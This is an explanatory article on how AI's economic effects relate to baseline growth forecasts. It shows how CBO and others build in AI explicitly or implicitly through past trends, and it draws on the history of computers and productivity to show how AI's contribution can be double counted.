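# AI's economic effects and what baseline growth forecasts already include

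## What a baseline forecast is and how AI can be inside it

A baseline forecast is the central projection that an institution publishes for an economy and compares other outcomes against. Budget offices and central banks publish such forecasts regularly, usually as a path of yearly growth rates. These rates often already include some growth from artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster may have added a stated amount for AI, or may have projected forward a past growth rate that came partly from new technology. Many economists have also published estimates of how much AI will add to growth. Adding one of these estimates to an official rate that already includes some AI gives a total that is too high.

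### Output, productivity and the growth-accounting identity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the goods and services an economy produces. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes, and "economic growth" normally means growth in real GDP. Real GDP can rise because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour, which is called labour productivity.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress, has published its method in some detail and is a convenient illustration. In an account of its policy growth model, CBO (2021) splits growth into three parts:

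growth of GDP = growth of TFP + (1 − α) × growth of hours + α × growth of capital services

TFP stands for total factor productivity. Capital services are the use an economy gets in a year from its machines, buildings and software (CBO also counts owner-occupied housing). The weight α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and 1 − α is labour's share. If α is one third, 3% more capital adds about 1% to output. CBO applies the equation to potential output, the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation, but it also works for actual output.

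Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives labour productivity:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + α × (growth of capital services − growth of hours)

The second term is capital deepening, the growth in capital per hour worked. A firm deepens its capital when it buys each clerk a second computer, and raises its TFP when it gets more done with the same clerks and computers. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organisation RAND, separates out one more component, labour quality, which is the education, training and experience of the workforce. CBO's equation measures labour only in hours, so changes in workers' skills end up in its TFP figure.

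TFP is therefore a remainder. CBO (2019) calls it "a measure of unexplained growth", which covers every economic development other than the growth of labour and capital, although people often describe it as technological progress. The identity has no separate term for AI, so chips and data centres enter through capital services, while better ways of working with them enter through TFP. In CBO's model, a rise in TFP also raises the return on capital, which encourages saving and investment, so output eventually rises by more than the TFP gain alone.

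CBO usually quotes TFP growth for the nonfarm business sector, which makes up about 75% of potential output. An estimate of AI's effect on TFP in that sector therefore needs converting to a whole-economy figure before it is added to a GDP forecast. In CBO's 2021 projections for the following thirty years, TFP growth of 1.1% a year in the sector corresponded to 0.8% for the whole economy and, once growth in labour and capital was added, to GDP growth of 1.8%. The conversion matters because small differences in growth accumulate. When CBO raised the sector's TFP growth from 1.1% to 1.6% in the same exercise, projected federal debt in 2051 fell from 202% of GDP to 156%.

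### Building a ten-year projection

CBO's baseline assumes that the laws governing taxes and spending stay generally unchanged. Under that assumption, CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so the baseline should include the effects of any technology that forecasters expect to matter to the economy.

The forecast begins with potential output. According to an older CBO description, the forecaster first projects the growth of the labour force, the rate of national saving and the growth of TFP. The model then calculates how much capital the economy accumulates, and the production equation combines labour, capital and TFP to give potential output. *Estimating and Projecting Potential Output Using CBO's Forecasting Growth Model* (Shackleton 2018) describes potential output as a key input to the agency's economic forecasts and budget projections.

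A second model projects actual output, which can be above or below potential for some years as demand fluctuates. In the second half of the ten-year forecast, CBO projects that actual output grows at the same rate as potential output, while its level stays about half a percent lower on average. The growth forecast for those years therefore depends on the forecasts of labour, capital and TFP, so any assumption about TFP growth directly affects it.

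CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow 2.1% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036. The slowdown comes from potential labour force productivity, which is potential output per member of the labour force, whereas the identity above uses output per hour. CBO also gives a two-thirds chance that real GDP growth in 2026 falls between 0.5% and 3.9%. That range is far wider than most estimates of AI's yearly effect, so one year's growth figure is very weak evidence of whether a forecaster allowed the right amount for AI.

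### Explicit and implicit inclusion

Most of the difficulty lies in the TFP assumption, because the model does not generate it. In *CBO's Economic Forecast*, presented at a seminar in July 2025, CBO economist Betz (2025) explained that the agency starts its projection of long-run TFP growth from a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years. It then adds the effects of policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period, such as the surge in immigration before 2025. CBO estimated that additional scientists and engineers would slowly raise TFP through innovation, and that an influx of younger and less educated workers would hold it down for about five years.

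AI can enter a baseline through explicit inclusion, where the forecaster adds a stated amount for its effect. In February 2026, CBO added 0.1 percentage point a year to its forecast of business-sector TFP growth to account for AI.

A baseline forecast can include AI implicitly, through the historical average it extends. An average over the 25 years to 2025 includes whatever businesses gained from the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. A forecaster who extends it assumes that something will go on contributing at a similar pace, without naming what. If AI turns out to be that something, part of its contribution was in the baseline before anyone made an adjustment. Quartz, in *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, reported CBO's view that AI might accelerate the development of new products and tasks, or might only keep innovation going at the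 pace of the past two decades. In the second case, even a small explicit addition for AI would count some growth twice.

A forecast can include AI's effects even when its headline growth figure is unremarkable. In January 2026, CBO forecast that real GDP would grow by 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, with generative AI adoption among the factors supporting growth. Slower labour force growth and a fading boost to demand from the 2025 tax and spending law reduce growth in the forecast.

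### The overlap arithmetic

Let *n* be growth in the no-AI counterfactual, where the AI in question does not exist. Let *a* be the gross AI contribution, the difference that AI makes to growth. Expected growth is then *n* + *a*.

A published baseline *b* has the same two parts, but in the forecaster's own version: a no-AI trend *n′* and an amount of AI *a′*, which may be zero. The increment over baseline is expected growth minus what the baseline already contains:

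increment = *n* + *a* − *b* = (*n* − *n′*) + (*a* − *a′*)

The first bracket is a disagreement about the rest of the economy, and the second is the AI that the baseline leaves out. Adding all of *a* to *b* ignores both. If the forecaster has the non-AI part right, the sum is too high by exactly *a′*, which is the overlap.

Suppose a baseline has TFP growth of 1.1% a year, including 0.1 percentage point from AI, and a study finds a gross AI contribution of 0.5 point. The non-AI part of the baseline is 1.0%, so expected growth is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5%, which is 0.4 point above the baseline. Adding the full 0.5 point to 1.1% would give 1.6%, which counts the baseline's 0.1 point from AI twice.

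This holds only if growth without AI would be 1.0%. The table varies that no-AI trend while holding the baseline at 1.1% and the study's finding at 0.5 percentage points.

| True no-AI growth | Gross AI contribution | Expected growth | Increment over the 1.1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.5 point | 1.5% | 0.4 point |
| 0.8% | 0.5 point | 1.3% | 0.2 point |
| 0.6% | 0.5 point | 1.1% | none |

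In the last row, the study is entirely right about AI, yet the baseline needs no revision. This could happen because older sources of growth are running down faster than the forecaster assumed. It could also happen because the forecaster's "non-AI" trend already included AI, by extrapolating past gains from technology that only AI will now supply. The published figures would look the same in either case, since nobody can observe what growth would have been without AI. The forecaster may also have set the no-AI trend too low. If the true trend were 1.2%, expected growth would be 1.7%, above even the careless sum.

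A tenth of a percentage point of annual growth compounds to about 1% of output over ten years. CBO's budget figures for 2026 imply a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, so 1% would be about $320 billion a year at today's size. If the tenth of a point applies only to business-sector TFP, the direct effect on output is about three quarters as large, before counting any extra investment that results.

### Three meanings of "AI adds half a point"

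A claim that AI adds some number of percentage points to growth is incomplete without a stated comparison, and three comparisons are common.

One possible baseline is a world without AI. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) will be 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI. This is a gross contribution, so anyone using it to revise an official forecast would first have to subtract any AI effect the forecast already includes.

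Another is a published baseline. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine a scenario in which AI raises business-sector TFP growth by 0.5 point a year, from CBO's projected 1.1% to 1.6%. They state that CBO's projections already include 0.1 point for AI over the coming decade and that their scenarios add to it, so 1.6% is the correct sum. If CBO's non-AI trend is right, AI's gross contribution in that first decade is 0.6 point a year. The half point in this scenario is therefore a different quantity from the half point in the worked example.

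It is easy to lose track of whether a baseline forecast already includes AI. Columbia Gorge News described CBO's 0.1-point boost from AI as coming "on top of" the 1.1% when it reported Elmendorf's remark that he would put in a bigger boost. In the paper Elmendorf wrote with Dynan and Sheiner, the 0.1 point is already part of CBO's projections.

The third comparison, with recent growth, is the least informative about AI. Sytsma compared average productivity growth since 2023 with that of 2010–2019. The contribution of capital deepening had risen from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year and that of labour quality from about 0.2 to 0.4, with a modest improvement in TFP. Sytsma rightly calls the comparison purely descriptive, since many things changed between the two periods. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*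 (2026) that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Growth can exceed its recent average with little help from AI, and it can merely match that average even when AI contributes a great deal if other sources of growth have weakened.

Some estimates of AI's effect on growth are quoted without a baseline. Sytsma also quotes an expected increase in productivity growth of 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points through 2040, but does not specify whether the increase is relative to a no-AI path, an official forecast or the recent past. A reader therefore cannot safely add this range to another growth figure.

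### Level effects and growth effects

The remaining ambiguity is about how long growth stays higher. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, spread over the years in which businesses adopt a technology. Growth is faster during those years and then returns to its old rate, leaving the economy permanently larger than it would otherwise have been. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate, so output keeps moving further above its old path.

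Arnon projects that AI will raise the level of TFP but barely change its long-run growth rate. AI adds 0.01 percentage point to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 point in 2027, 0.18 point in 2030 and about 0.2 point at the peak in 2032. As adoption slows, the contribution falls to around 0.1 point by the end of the 2030s and continues to shrink. A little under 0.04 point a year remains permanently, because the industries most exposed to AI also have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy. The level of TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Applying the peak figure of 0.2 point to every year from 2025 to 2075 would give a gain of more than 10%.

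In the scenario of Dynan and colleagues, by contrast, the additional half point continues for thirty years. It directly adds about 0.38 point to annual GDP growth, because the business sector is only three quarters of the economy. With the investment and other adjustments that follow, GDP is about 5% higher after one decade, 10% after two and 16% after three. A level effect of 5% would look much the same over the first ten years and differ only afterwards. A thirty-year budget projection therefore depends on how long the forecaster expects AI's contribution to last. Dynan and colleagues note that CBO has not publicly quantified its AI assumption beyond the first decade, so the size of the overlap in later years is unknown.

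## How extrapolating past growth carries new technology into the forecast

A forecast that extends past TFP growth can include AI implicitly, because new technology produced much of that growth. Depending on the years averaged, past growth includes gains from electricity, engines, semiconductors or the internet. Those gains cannot recur, because a factory replaces steam with electric power only once. The forecast will come true only if new technologies contribute about as much as the earlier ones did on average, or if another source of growth increases enough to make up the difference.

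A forecast made today by extrapolating past growth implicitly includes gains from new technology, and AI is the obvious candidate for that technology. How much of AI's contribution the forecast already includes depends on how far growth would fall without AI.

### Two per cent a year since 1870

The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. This measure is GDP divided by population, so it reflects changes in employment as well as in productivity. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) reports that it rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, at 2009 prices.

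Several general-purpose technologies arrived during those years. These are technologies, such as electricity or the computer, that spread across most industries and prompt further inventions. The published version of Jones's essay, as quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), lists electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet, among others. Jones concludes that none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

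Jones draws two scenarios from this history. In one, AI speeds up growth. In the other, which Jones calls "business as usual", the great inventions of the past kept growth from slowing, and AI is the latest of them, allowing 2% growth to continue for a while longer. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) had already suggested that a new general-purpose technology every few decades might be what sustained the trend. It also describes projecting 2% growth into the future as a simple forecast that has worked very well historically. If business as usual is the right description, that forecast already includes AI's entire contribution.

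The scenario requires older technologies to contribute less to growth over time. Computers show one way this can happen. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) estimated that payments for computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% of US GDP during the 1990s and have since fallen to about 2%. Businesses kept buying more computing power, but its price fell faster than the quantity rose. A further improvement in computers therefore affects a smaller share of the economy's costs.

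### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides more systematic evidence that growth becomes harder to sustain. It calculates research productivity by dividing US TFP growth in each decade by the effective number of researchers. That number is spending on research, software and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. It has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year.

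"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found declines in research productivity in its case studies. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year, and it fell in more than 85% of the companies studied. New fields don't seem to have offset the declines within existing ones. The economy-wide figures include every field that opened up after the 1930s and still show a steep decline.

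According to the OECD, much of the argument among economists is about whether the paper's measure of research productivity is appropriate. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. This is the right definition for a growth forecast, since the forecast is itself a percentage.

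A harder question is how quickly the decline would pull down the no-AI trend. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses this equation:

growth of *A* = *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *R* is research effort, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Jones finds that US data roughly fit β = 3 if λ = 1. Growth then settles at one third of the growth rate of research effort. US research employment grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. That slowdown would eventually lower growth from about 1.1% to 0.7%.

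The adjustment is slow, however. Starting from 1.1%, growth in the equation is just under 1.0% after ten years and takes about 24 years to fall halfway to 0.7%. This is only a rough guide, because American companies also use ideas from abroad and some of the slowdown has presumably happened already, but it suggests that falling research productivity takes only about a tenth of a point off growth over a ten-year forecast and roughly twice that over a thirty-year projection. The ten-year loss is as much as CBO's explicit addition for AI, but much less than a strong version of business as usual would require.

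### Lasting and temporary sources of growth

Research is only one source of the 2% trend. Jones's 2021 paper divides growth in US income per person since the 1950s into five parts, most of which cannot continue indefinitely.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 | No, years of schooling level off |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No, the share has a ceiling |
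| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | No, for the same reason |
| Better matching of people to jobs | 0.3 | No, it ends once the matching is as good as it can be |
| A larger population, and so more researchers | 0.3 | Only while the population grows |

The first four rows are level effects that happened to last half a century. Electricity and computers have no rows of their own because the accounting attributes growth to the research that produced them. The two research rows together account for 1.0 percentage point of annual growth, which includes the contribution of every new technology of the period.

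Jones calls this split a back-of-the-envelope calculation, "pencils in" the 0.3 for better matching, and assumes rather than estimates how strongly research effort affects income. The division between temporary and lasting growth matters more here than the exact figures. Education is the clearest case of temporary growth, because the shares of young Americans finishing high school and college have levelled off since the 1990s. CBO's TFP figure includes past gains in education, so extending it assumes that something will replace rising education as a source of growth and that another technology will succeed the computer.

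### A large contribution that leaves growth unchanged

Suppose economy-wide TFP has been growing by 1.0% a year. The older sources of growth then weaken, and the no-AI trend falls to 0.6%, while AI begins to add 0.4 percentage points a year. Measured TFP growth therefore stays at 1.0%.

After ten years TFP is 10.5% higher than at the start. Without AI it would have been 6.2% higher, so AI has made the economy about 4% larger, before counting any extra investment. For the United States that is roughly $1.3 trillion a year at today's size. Yet growth is the same before and after AI, so someone comparing the two periods might conclude that AI had no effect.

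A forecaster who extended the old 1.0% growth rate would have been exactly right, but adding AI's 0.4 percentage points to it would have overestimated output by about 4% after ten years.

The timing of the two changes also matters. If the no-AI trend falls five years before AI starts to contribute, measured growth drops to 0.6% and then returns to 1.0%, so the same contribution from AI looks like a boom. If AI arrives first, growth rises to 1.4% before falling back, and AI's contribution may seem to have faded.

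### How far the history supports business as usual

Average growth could have stayed steady simply because a growing number of researchers produced a fairly steady flow of improvements, of which the famous inventions were only the most visible. A steady average therefore doesn't show that each new technology offset a decline. If this simpler explanation is right, growth would slow when research effort stopped growing, whether or not another general-purpose technology arrived. The research by Bloom and colleagues fits this explanation at least as well, since in their figures a 23-fold increase in research effort offsets falling research productivity.

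The average is also less steady than it looks on a 150-year chart. Jones calculates that income per person grew 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% a year from 1929 to 2007. The difference of almost half a percentage point is more than twice the largest yearly contribution that Arnon expects from generative AI. The long-run record can rule out that electricity or computers doubled the growth rate, but not that they raised it by a few tenths of a point, which is the range of many estimates for AI.

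No one can observe how the economy would have grown without electricity, so the claim that growth would have slowed depends on a model of where growth comes from. Estimates of how the economy would grow today without AI depend on such a model too.

Jones treats business as usual as a scenario, not a prediction. The other scenario, faster growth, is "distinctly possible" according to the abstract of the 2026 essay. In the San Francisco talk, Jones admitted to a professional bias towards the pessimistic view but found the case for profound change over 25 years persuasive. The main reason is that AI could do research itself, which would raise the research effort in the equation above without more people. In simulations by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth does accelerate, but gradually. Jones notes that many earlier inventions also automated parts of research, and it is still unclear how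 much of the work AI can take over.

History before 1870 gives less support to a constant growth rate. In western Europe and the United States, income per person grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94% between 1900 and 2006, according to Jones's 2015 paper. Since the growth rate has changed before, 150 years of steady growth are weak evidence that it will never change again.

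Adding AI's full gross contribution to a baseline forecast requires a reason to think that the other sources of growth will keep up their old pace. The history does not provide one, and stagnating education and slower growth in research employment are reasons to doubt that they will.

### The choice of window

A forecaster also has to decide which past years to average. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, gives average labour productivity growth of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) gives 2.2% for the nonfarm business sector over the whole period since the Second World War. ITIF's two averages differ by 0.7 percentage points, more than many estimates of the gain from AI.

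The longer averages include the postwar boom that ended in the early 1970s and the computer boom around the turn of the century. An average since 2007 includes the effects of smartphones and cloud computing but neither boom. The table uses each average as a baseline and shows how much a gross AI contribution of 0.5 point would add to it, under two assumptions about growth without AI.

| Years averaged | Baseline | Increment if no-AI growth is 1.6% | Increment if no-AI growth is 1.2% |
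|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–2007 | 2.3% | −0.2 point | −0.6 point |
| Whole postwar period | 2.2% | −0.1 point | −0.5 point |
| Since 2007 | 1.6% | +0.5 point | +0.1 point |

A forecaster can therefore use the same study of AI to justify raising one forecast and lowering another. Forecasts based on the longer averages already include a larger boom than the study predicts. The full half point can be added to a forecast based on the average since 2007, but only if the older sources of growth don't weaken.

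ITIF explains the swings with long-wave theory, in which growth rises as businesses put a general-purpose technology to use and falls as they exhaust its possibilities. If that is right, an average is most informative when it covers complete waves. A forecast based on only part of a wave leaves out the next boom if that part was slow, or extends the boom indefinitely if it was fast. But the dates of the waves become clear only afterwards, so forecasters cannot rely on the theory alone to choose which years to average.

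A moving window creates another problem. CBO's 25-year average, as Betz described it in 2025, still included the last years of the computer boom, which will drop out over the next few forecasts. If a window contains five years of 3.0% growth and twenty years of 1.5%, the simple average is 1.8%. Once five more years of 1.5% growth replace the five fast years, the average falls to 1.5%, even though current growth has not changed. The size of the drop would differ for CBO because it weights its average. If a forecaster added 0.3 point for AI at the same time, the total would stay at 1.8%, but the forecast would now explicitly attribute to AI the 0.3 point that had implicitly come from computers.

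### Filters and regime-switching models

Statistical methods can reduce the need to choose a window by hand. A Kalman filter separates a slowly changing trend from short-term noise, and in its simplest form it updates the trend each time new data arrive:

new trend estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1. Productivity data are noisy (year-over-year growth has ranged from −2% to 7%), so the best gain is small. If the gain is 0.1 with yearly data and trend growth jumps from 1.5% to 3.0%, the estimate of trend growth reaches only about 2.1% after five years and 2.5% after ten.

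Forecasters have behaved in much the same way. In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, Williams (2026) found that a filter's estimates closely matched forecasts by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in the 1970s and by private forecasters over the past 35 years, even in the two decades after economists developed the model. In the 1970s the council lowered its trend estimate only gradually after productivity growth had slowed, then cut it sharply in 1979. Forecasters also took several years to fully recognise the faster growth of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

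When a forecaster updates trend growth gradually from past data, the baseline at first contains little of the growth that AI adds. Each later forecast includes more of it, even if the forecaster never explicitly adjusts for AI. An estimate of AI's effect that was a fair addition to a 2026 baseline could be mostly double counting if added to a 2032 baseline. If the contribution of older technologies is fading instead, the estimated trend stays too high for years, and the forecast includes growth that only a newer technology could supply.

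Regime-switching models allow faster changes. They assume that productivity growth alternates between a fast and a slow state, and calculate the probability of each. The Cleveland Fed model uses wages and consumption as well as productivity, and puts trend growth at 3.0% in the fast state and 1.3% in the slow one. It would have detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, using only the data available at the time. It has also given false signals, mainly around recessions.

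In November 2024, the probability of the fast state estimated with this model was 41%. Weighting the two growth rates by their probabilities gives an expected current trend of 2.0%. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, reported that St. Louis Fed staff, using the same approach, estimated a 25% probability for the first quarter of 2026. With the same two growth rates, that probability would lower the expected trend to 1.7%. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is three times CBO's addition for AI.

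The result also depends on the measure of productivity. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), using data to the end of 2025, estimated a 57% probability of the fast state from labour productivity but only 21% from TFP. Much of the rise to 41% in the Cleveland estimate came from revisions to official figures for earlier years.

Neither method identifies what causes a change in growth. A regime-switching model also estimates its fast rate from earlier booms, so a forecaster who uses it assumes the next boom will be about as large. In 2020, the San Francisco Fed's *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* used such a model to forecast productivity growth in 2025. The forecast was 0.6% if the slow state continued and 1.1% after allowing for a possible switch to the fast one. The extra half a percentage point came from the chance of a boom from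 any cause, so adding a separate estimate for AI to the 1.1% would have counted part of the same boom twice.

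## When forecasters added computers to the growth trend

Forecasters already faced these problems with computers. The measured contribution of computers to US productivity growth was small for decades, rose sharply in the second half of the 1990s and later faded. At each stage, forecasters had to decide how much of that contribution to include in the growth trend, and their published projections show their decisions.

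In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a *New York Times* book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had spent billions of dollars on information technology (IT), yet annual productivity growth, which had fallen by about 1.5 percentage points in the early 1970s, had not recovered. Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. Some thought businesses owned too few computers to affect the national figures. Others thought firms had not yet reorganised around them, or that the statistics missed much of what computers produced.

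### A small share of the capital stock

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, argued that there was little to explain. In growth accounting, the contribution of an input is its share of income multiplied by its growth rate. The stock of computer hardware in US nonfarm business grew by 27.6% a year from 1970 to 1992, but hardware earned only about 0.6% of the sector's income:

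0.006 × 27.6% ≈ 0.16 percentage point a year

No statistical agency records what computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it. They assumed that computers earned the same net return as other capital, 12.3% a year, plus enough to cover their loss of value, 24.3% a year. Each dollar of hardware therefore had to bring in almost 37 cents a year. Computers' share of income still stayed around 1% or less, because they made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings in 1993. Most of that income went on replacing obsolete machines, so after subtracting depreciation, computers contributed only 0.06 percentage point to growth.

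Even under more generous assumptions, the estimated contribution of computers was far smaller than the 1.5-point slowdown in productivity growth. One study of large firms had found a gross return of 81% on computers, which would raise the contribution to 0.35 point. Another had found that people who used a computer at work earned up to 15% more. The share of workers using one rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989, so if the higher pay reflected higher productivity, computers added 0.38 point a year. Adding software and computer staff to the original calculation gave 0.40 point for 1987–93.

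Oliner and Sichel also point out that their figure does not measure the difference between the actual economy and one without computers. Without computers, firms would presumably have bought more of other kinds of equipment. The contribution of other capital fell from 1.18 points a year in the 1970s to 0.88 in 1980–92, while that of computers rose from 0.09 to 0.21, so some of the new spending may have replaced the old. In that case, computers could have added less than 0.16 point to growth. They could also have added more, if they produced benefits that their owners did not capture as income. Growth accounting alone cannot determine which is true, and it has the same limitation when used to estimate what growth would be without AI.

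### Missing output and slow reorganisation

Statistics may understate what computers produce, since much of it is convenience, variety and speed. But even if the statistics missed a dollar of output from computers for every dollar they recorded, computers' contribution to growth would only double, to about 0.32 percentage point. Many computer services are also inputs that one business sells to another, and GDP counts only final products. Unrecorded improvements seem especially likely in financial services other than insurance, but these made up only 3.3% of GDP in 1992.

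Statisticians also missed improvements in quality long before the computer. A committee reporting in 1961 worried about televisions, synthetic fabrics and drugs. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse, because a constant error would lower measured growth by the same amount in both periods.

The economic historian Paul David offered a more hopeful explanation, based on the history of the electric motor. The main discoveries behind commercial electric power came between 1856 and 1880. At first, factories replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was, so they saved only modestly on power. Firms made larger gains when they reorganised production and materials handling around electricity. By 1919 electricity supplied half of the mechanical power in manufacturing, and productivity growth picked up sharply over the next decade.

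According to Oliner and Sichel, David loosely suggested that a technology brings its biggest gains after it has spread through about half the economy. About 37% of American workers used a computer on the job in 1989, and 47% did in 1993. Productivity growth began to accelerate about two years later, roughly when the analogy with electricity suggested it would. But electricity was a single precedent, and the share of workers who use a computer is a different measure from the share of factory power that comes from electricity.

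In Oliner and Sichel's optimistic projection, hardware and software together would contribute 0.49 percentage points to growth in 2003. In a "takeoff" scenario, where the net return on computers rose from 13.4% to 49%, they would contribute 0.91 percentage points. Oliner and Sichel doubted that a takeoff had begun, because firms would then have been buying computers much faster than before.

### The acceleration after 1995

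Firms soon did that. When Oliner and Sichel returned to the question in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they found that hardware and software had contributed 0.93 percentage point a year to output growth in 1996–99. The contribution had reached the takeoff figure several years early. Some of the difference arises because the later paper counts more kinds of software and measures the computer stock in a way that gives it more weight, but most of it comes from faster growth in the stock. The optimistic projection had hardware growing by 24% a year, in line with its 1993 rate, but it grew by 36%.

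Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, show that quality-adjusted computer prices fell by about 15% a year in the early 1990s and by almost 28% a year from 1995 to 1998. Businesses responded by buying far more computing power. Oliner and Sichel's 1994 method was sound, but it needed a forecast of how fast computers would improve, and they had based theirs on recent experience.

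Both teams then broke down the acceleration in labour productivity by source. Their results are close, although Jorgenson and Stiroh use a broader measure of output that includes the services of housing and household durables.

| Contribution to the acceleration, in percentage points a year | Oliner and Sichel, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Jorgenson and Stiroh, 1990–95 to 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.50 | 0.49 |
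| TFP | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Labour quality | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Total acceleration | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The use of IT across the economy contributed 0.46 point, almost all the capital deepening in Oliner and Sichel's column. Another 0.26 point came from greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them, which counts as TFP growth. Together, these account for about two thirds of the acceleration.

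Robert Gordon of Northwestern University disagreed. Firms work their existing staff harder in an expansion, so some of any productivity boom is temporary. In 1999, Gordon removed this temporary part, along with the effect of changes in how statisticians measured prices, and found that trend growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage point. Computer manufacturing could account for all of that rise. In data from later in 1999, the industry's labour productivity growth had risen from 25.1% to 35.1% a year, and its share of business output from 0.9% to 1.5%. Multiplying growth by share shows that the industry's contribution to overall productivity growth rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage point a year.

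(0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) ≈ 0.3 percentage point a year

On this view, computers had not raised trend productivity at the businesses that bought them. Gordon later made the argument about durable manufacturing as a whole, arguing that the new economy had made little difference outside that sector.

Oliner and Sichel arrived at almost the same figure as Gordon for computer production. They differed from him on the rest of the boom because they tried to explain the actual acceleration, without separating trend from cycle. Jorgenson and Stiroh partly agreed with Gordon. They traced much of the gain in TFP to the industries that produced IT and found little evidence that it spilled over to the industries that used it. Productivity grew slowly in finance and other services despite heavy investment in computers, though this may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring their output.

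The data soon weakened Gordon's strongest claim. After the national accounts were revised in October 1999, Gordon's own method showed the trend accelerating by 0.5 point, of which computer production did not explain 0.2 point. The 2001 recession was a better test, because a merely cyclical gain should have disappeared. Instead, labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2001, 4.8% in 2002 and 4.2% in 2003, according to figures published by early 2004. Gordon raised his estimate of the trend from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.5% in 2003. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a New York Fed staff report, describes an emerging consensus that both producing and using IT had contributed substantially to the revival.

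Economists are less certain how much the use of computers contributed. In 2008, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh reported that IT had become a less important source of growth after the dot-com crash of 2000. Some of the fastest productivity growth came after that crash, so heavy IT spending in the same years cannot explain it. Delayed gains from reorganisation might explain it, as David's argument and the later idea of a productivity J-curve suggest, but this is hard to show with national data.

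Economists also disagreed about how much computer hardware alone added to growth. Oliner and Sichel compared their estimate of 0.58 percentage point a year for 1996–98 with three others. Karl Whelan, at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated 0.82 point for the same years, and an early version of Jorgenson and Stiroh's work gave 0.36. Michael Kiley, also at the Board, estimated minus 0.27 point for 1985–98, assuming that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work. These estimates differ by about a percentage point even though the machines were already in use, so later estimates of AI's contribution may be no easier to reconcile.

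### How much of the boom was already in the trend

Computers were already contributing to growth before 1995, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have included some of their later contribution. Oliner and Sichel's figures can be rearranged to show how much.

| Percentage points a year | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of IT capital | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| TFP in making computers and their chips | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
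| Total from IT | 0.69 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Growth of labour productivity | 1.61 | 2.66 | 1.05 |

Suppose a forecaster in 1995 had extended the 1.61% average and also knew exactly how much IT was about to contribute. Adding the full 1.41 points would have given a forecast of 3.0%, which was too high even though the rest of the economy also did better than before. The correct addition was 0.72 point, for a forecast of 2.3%, because the baseline already implicitly included about half of IT's contribution. At the time, many economists were asking why computers had contributed so little.

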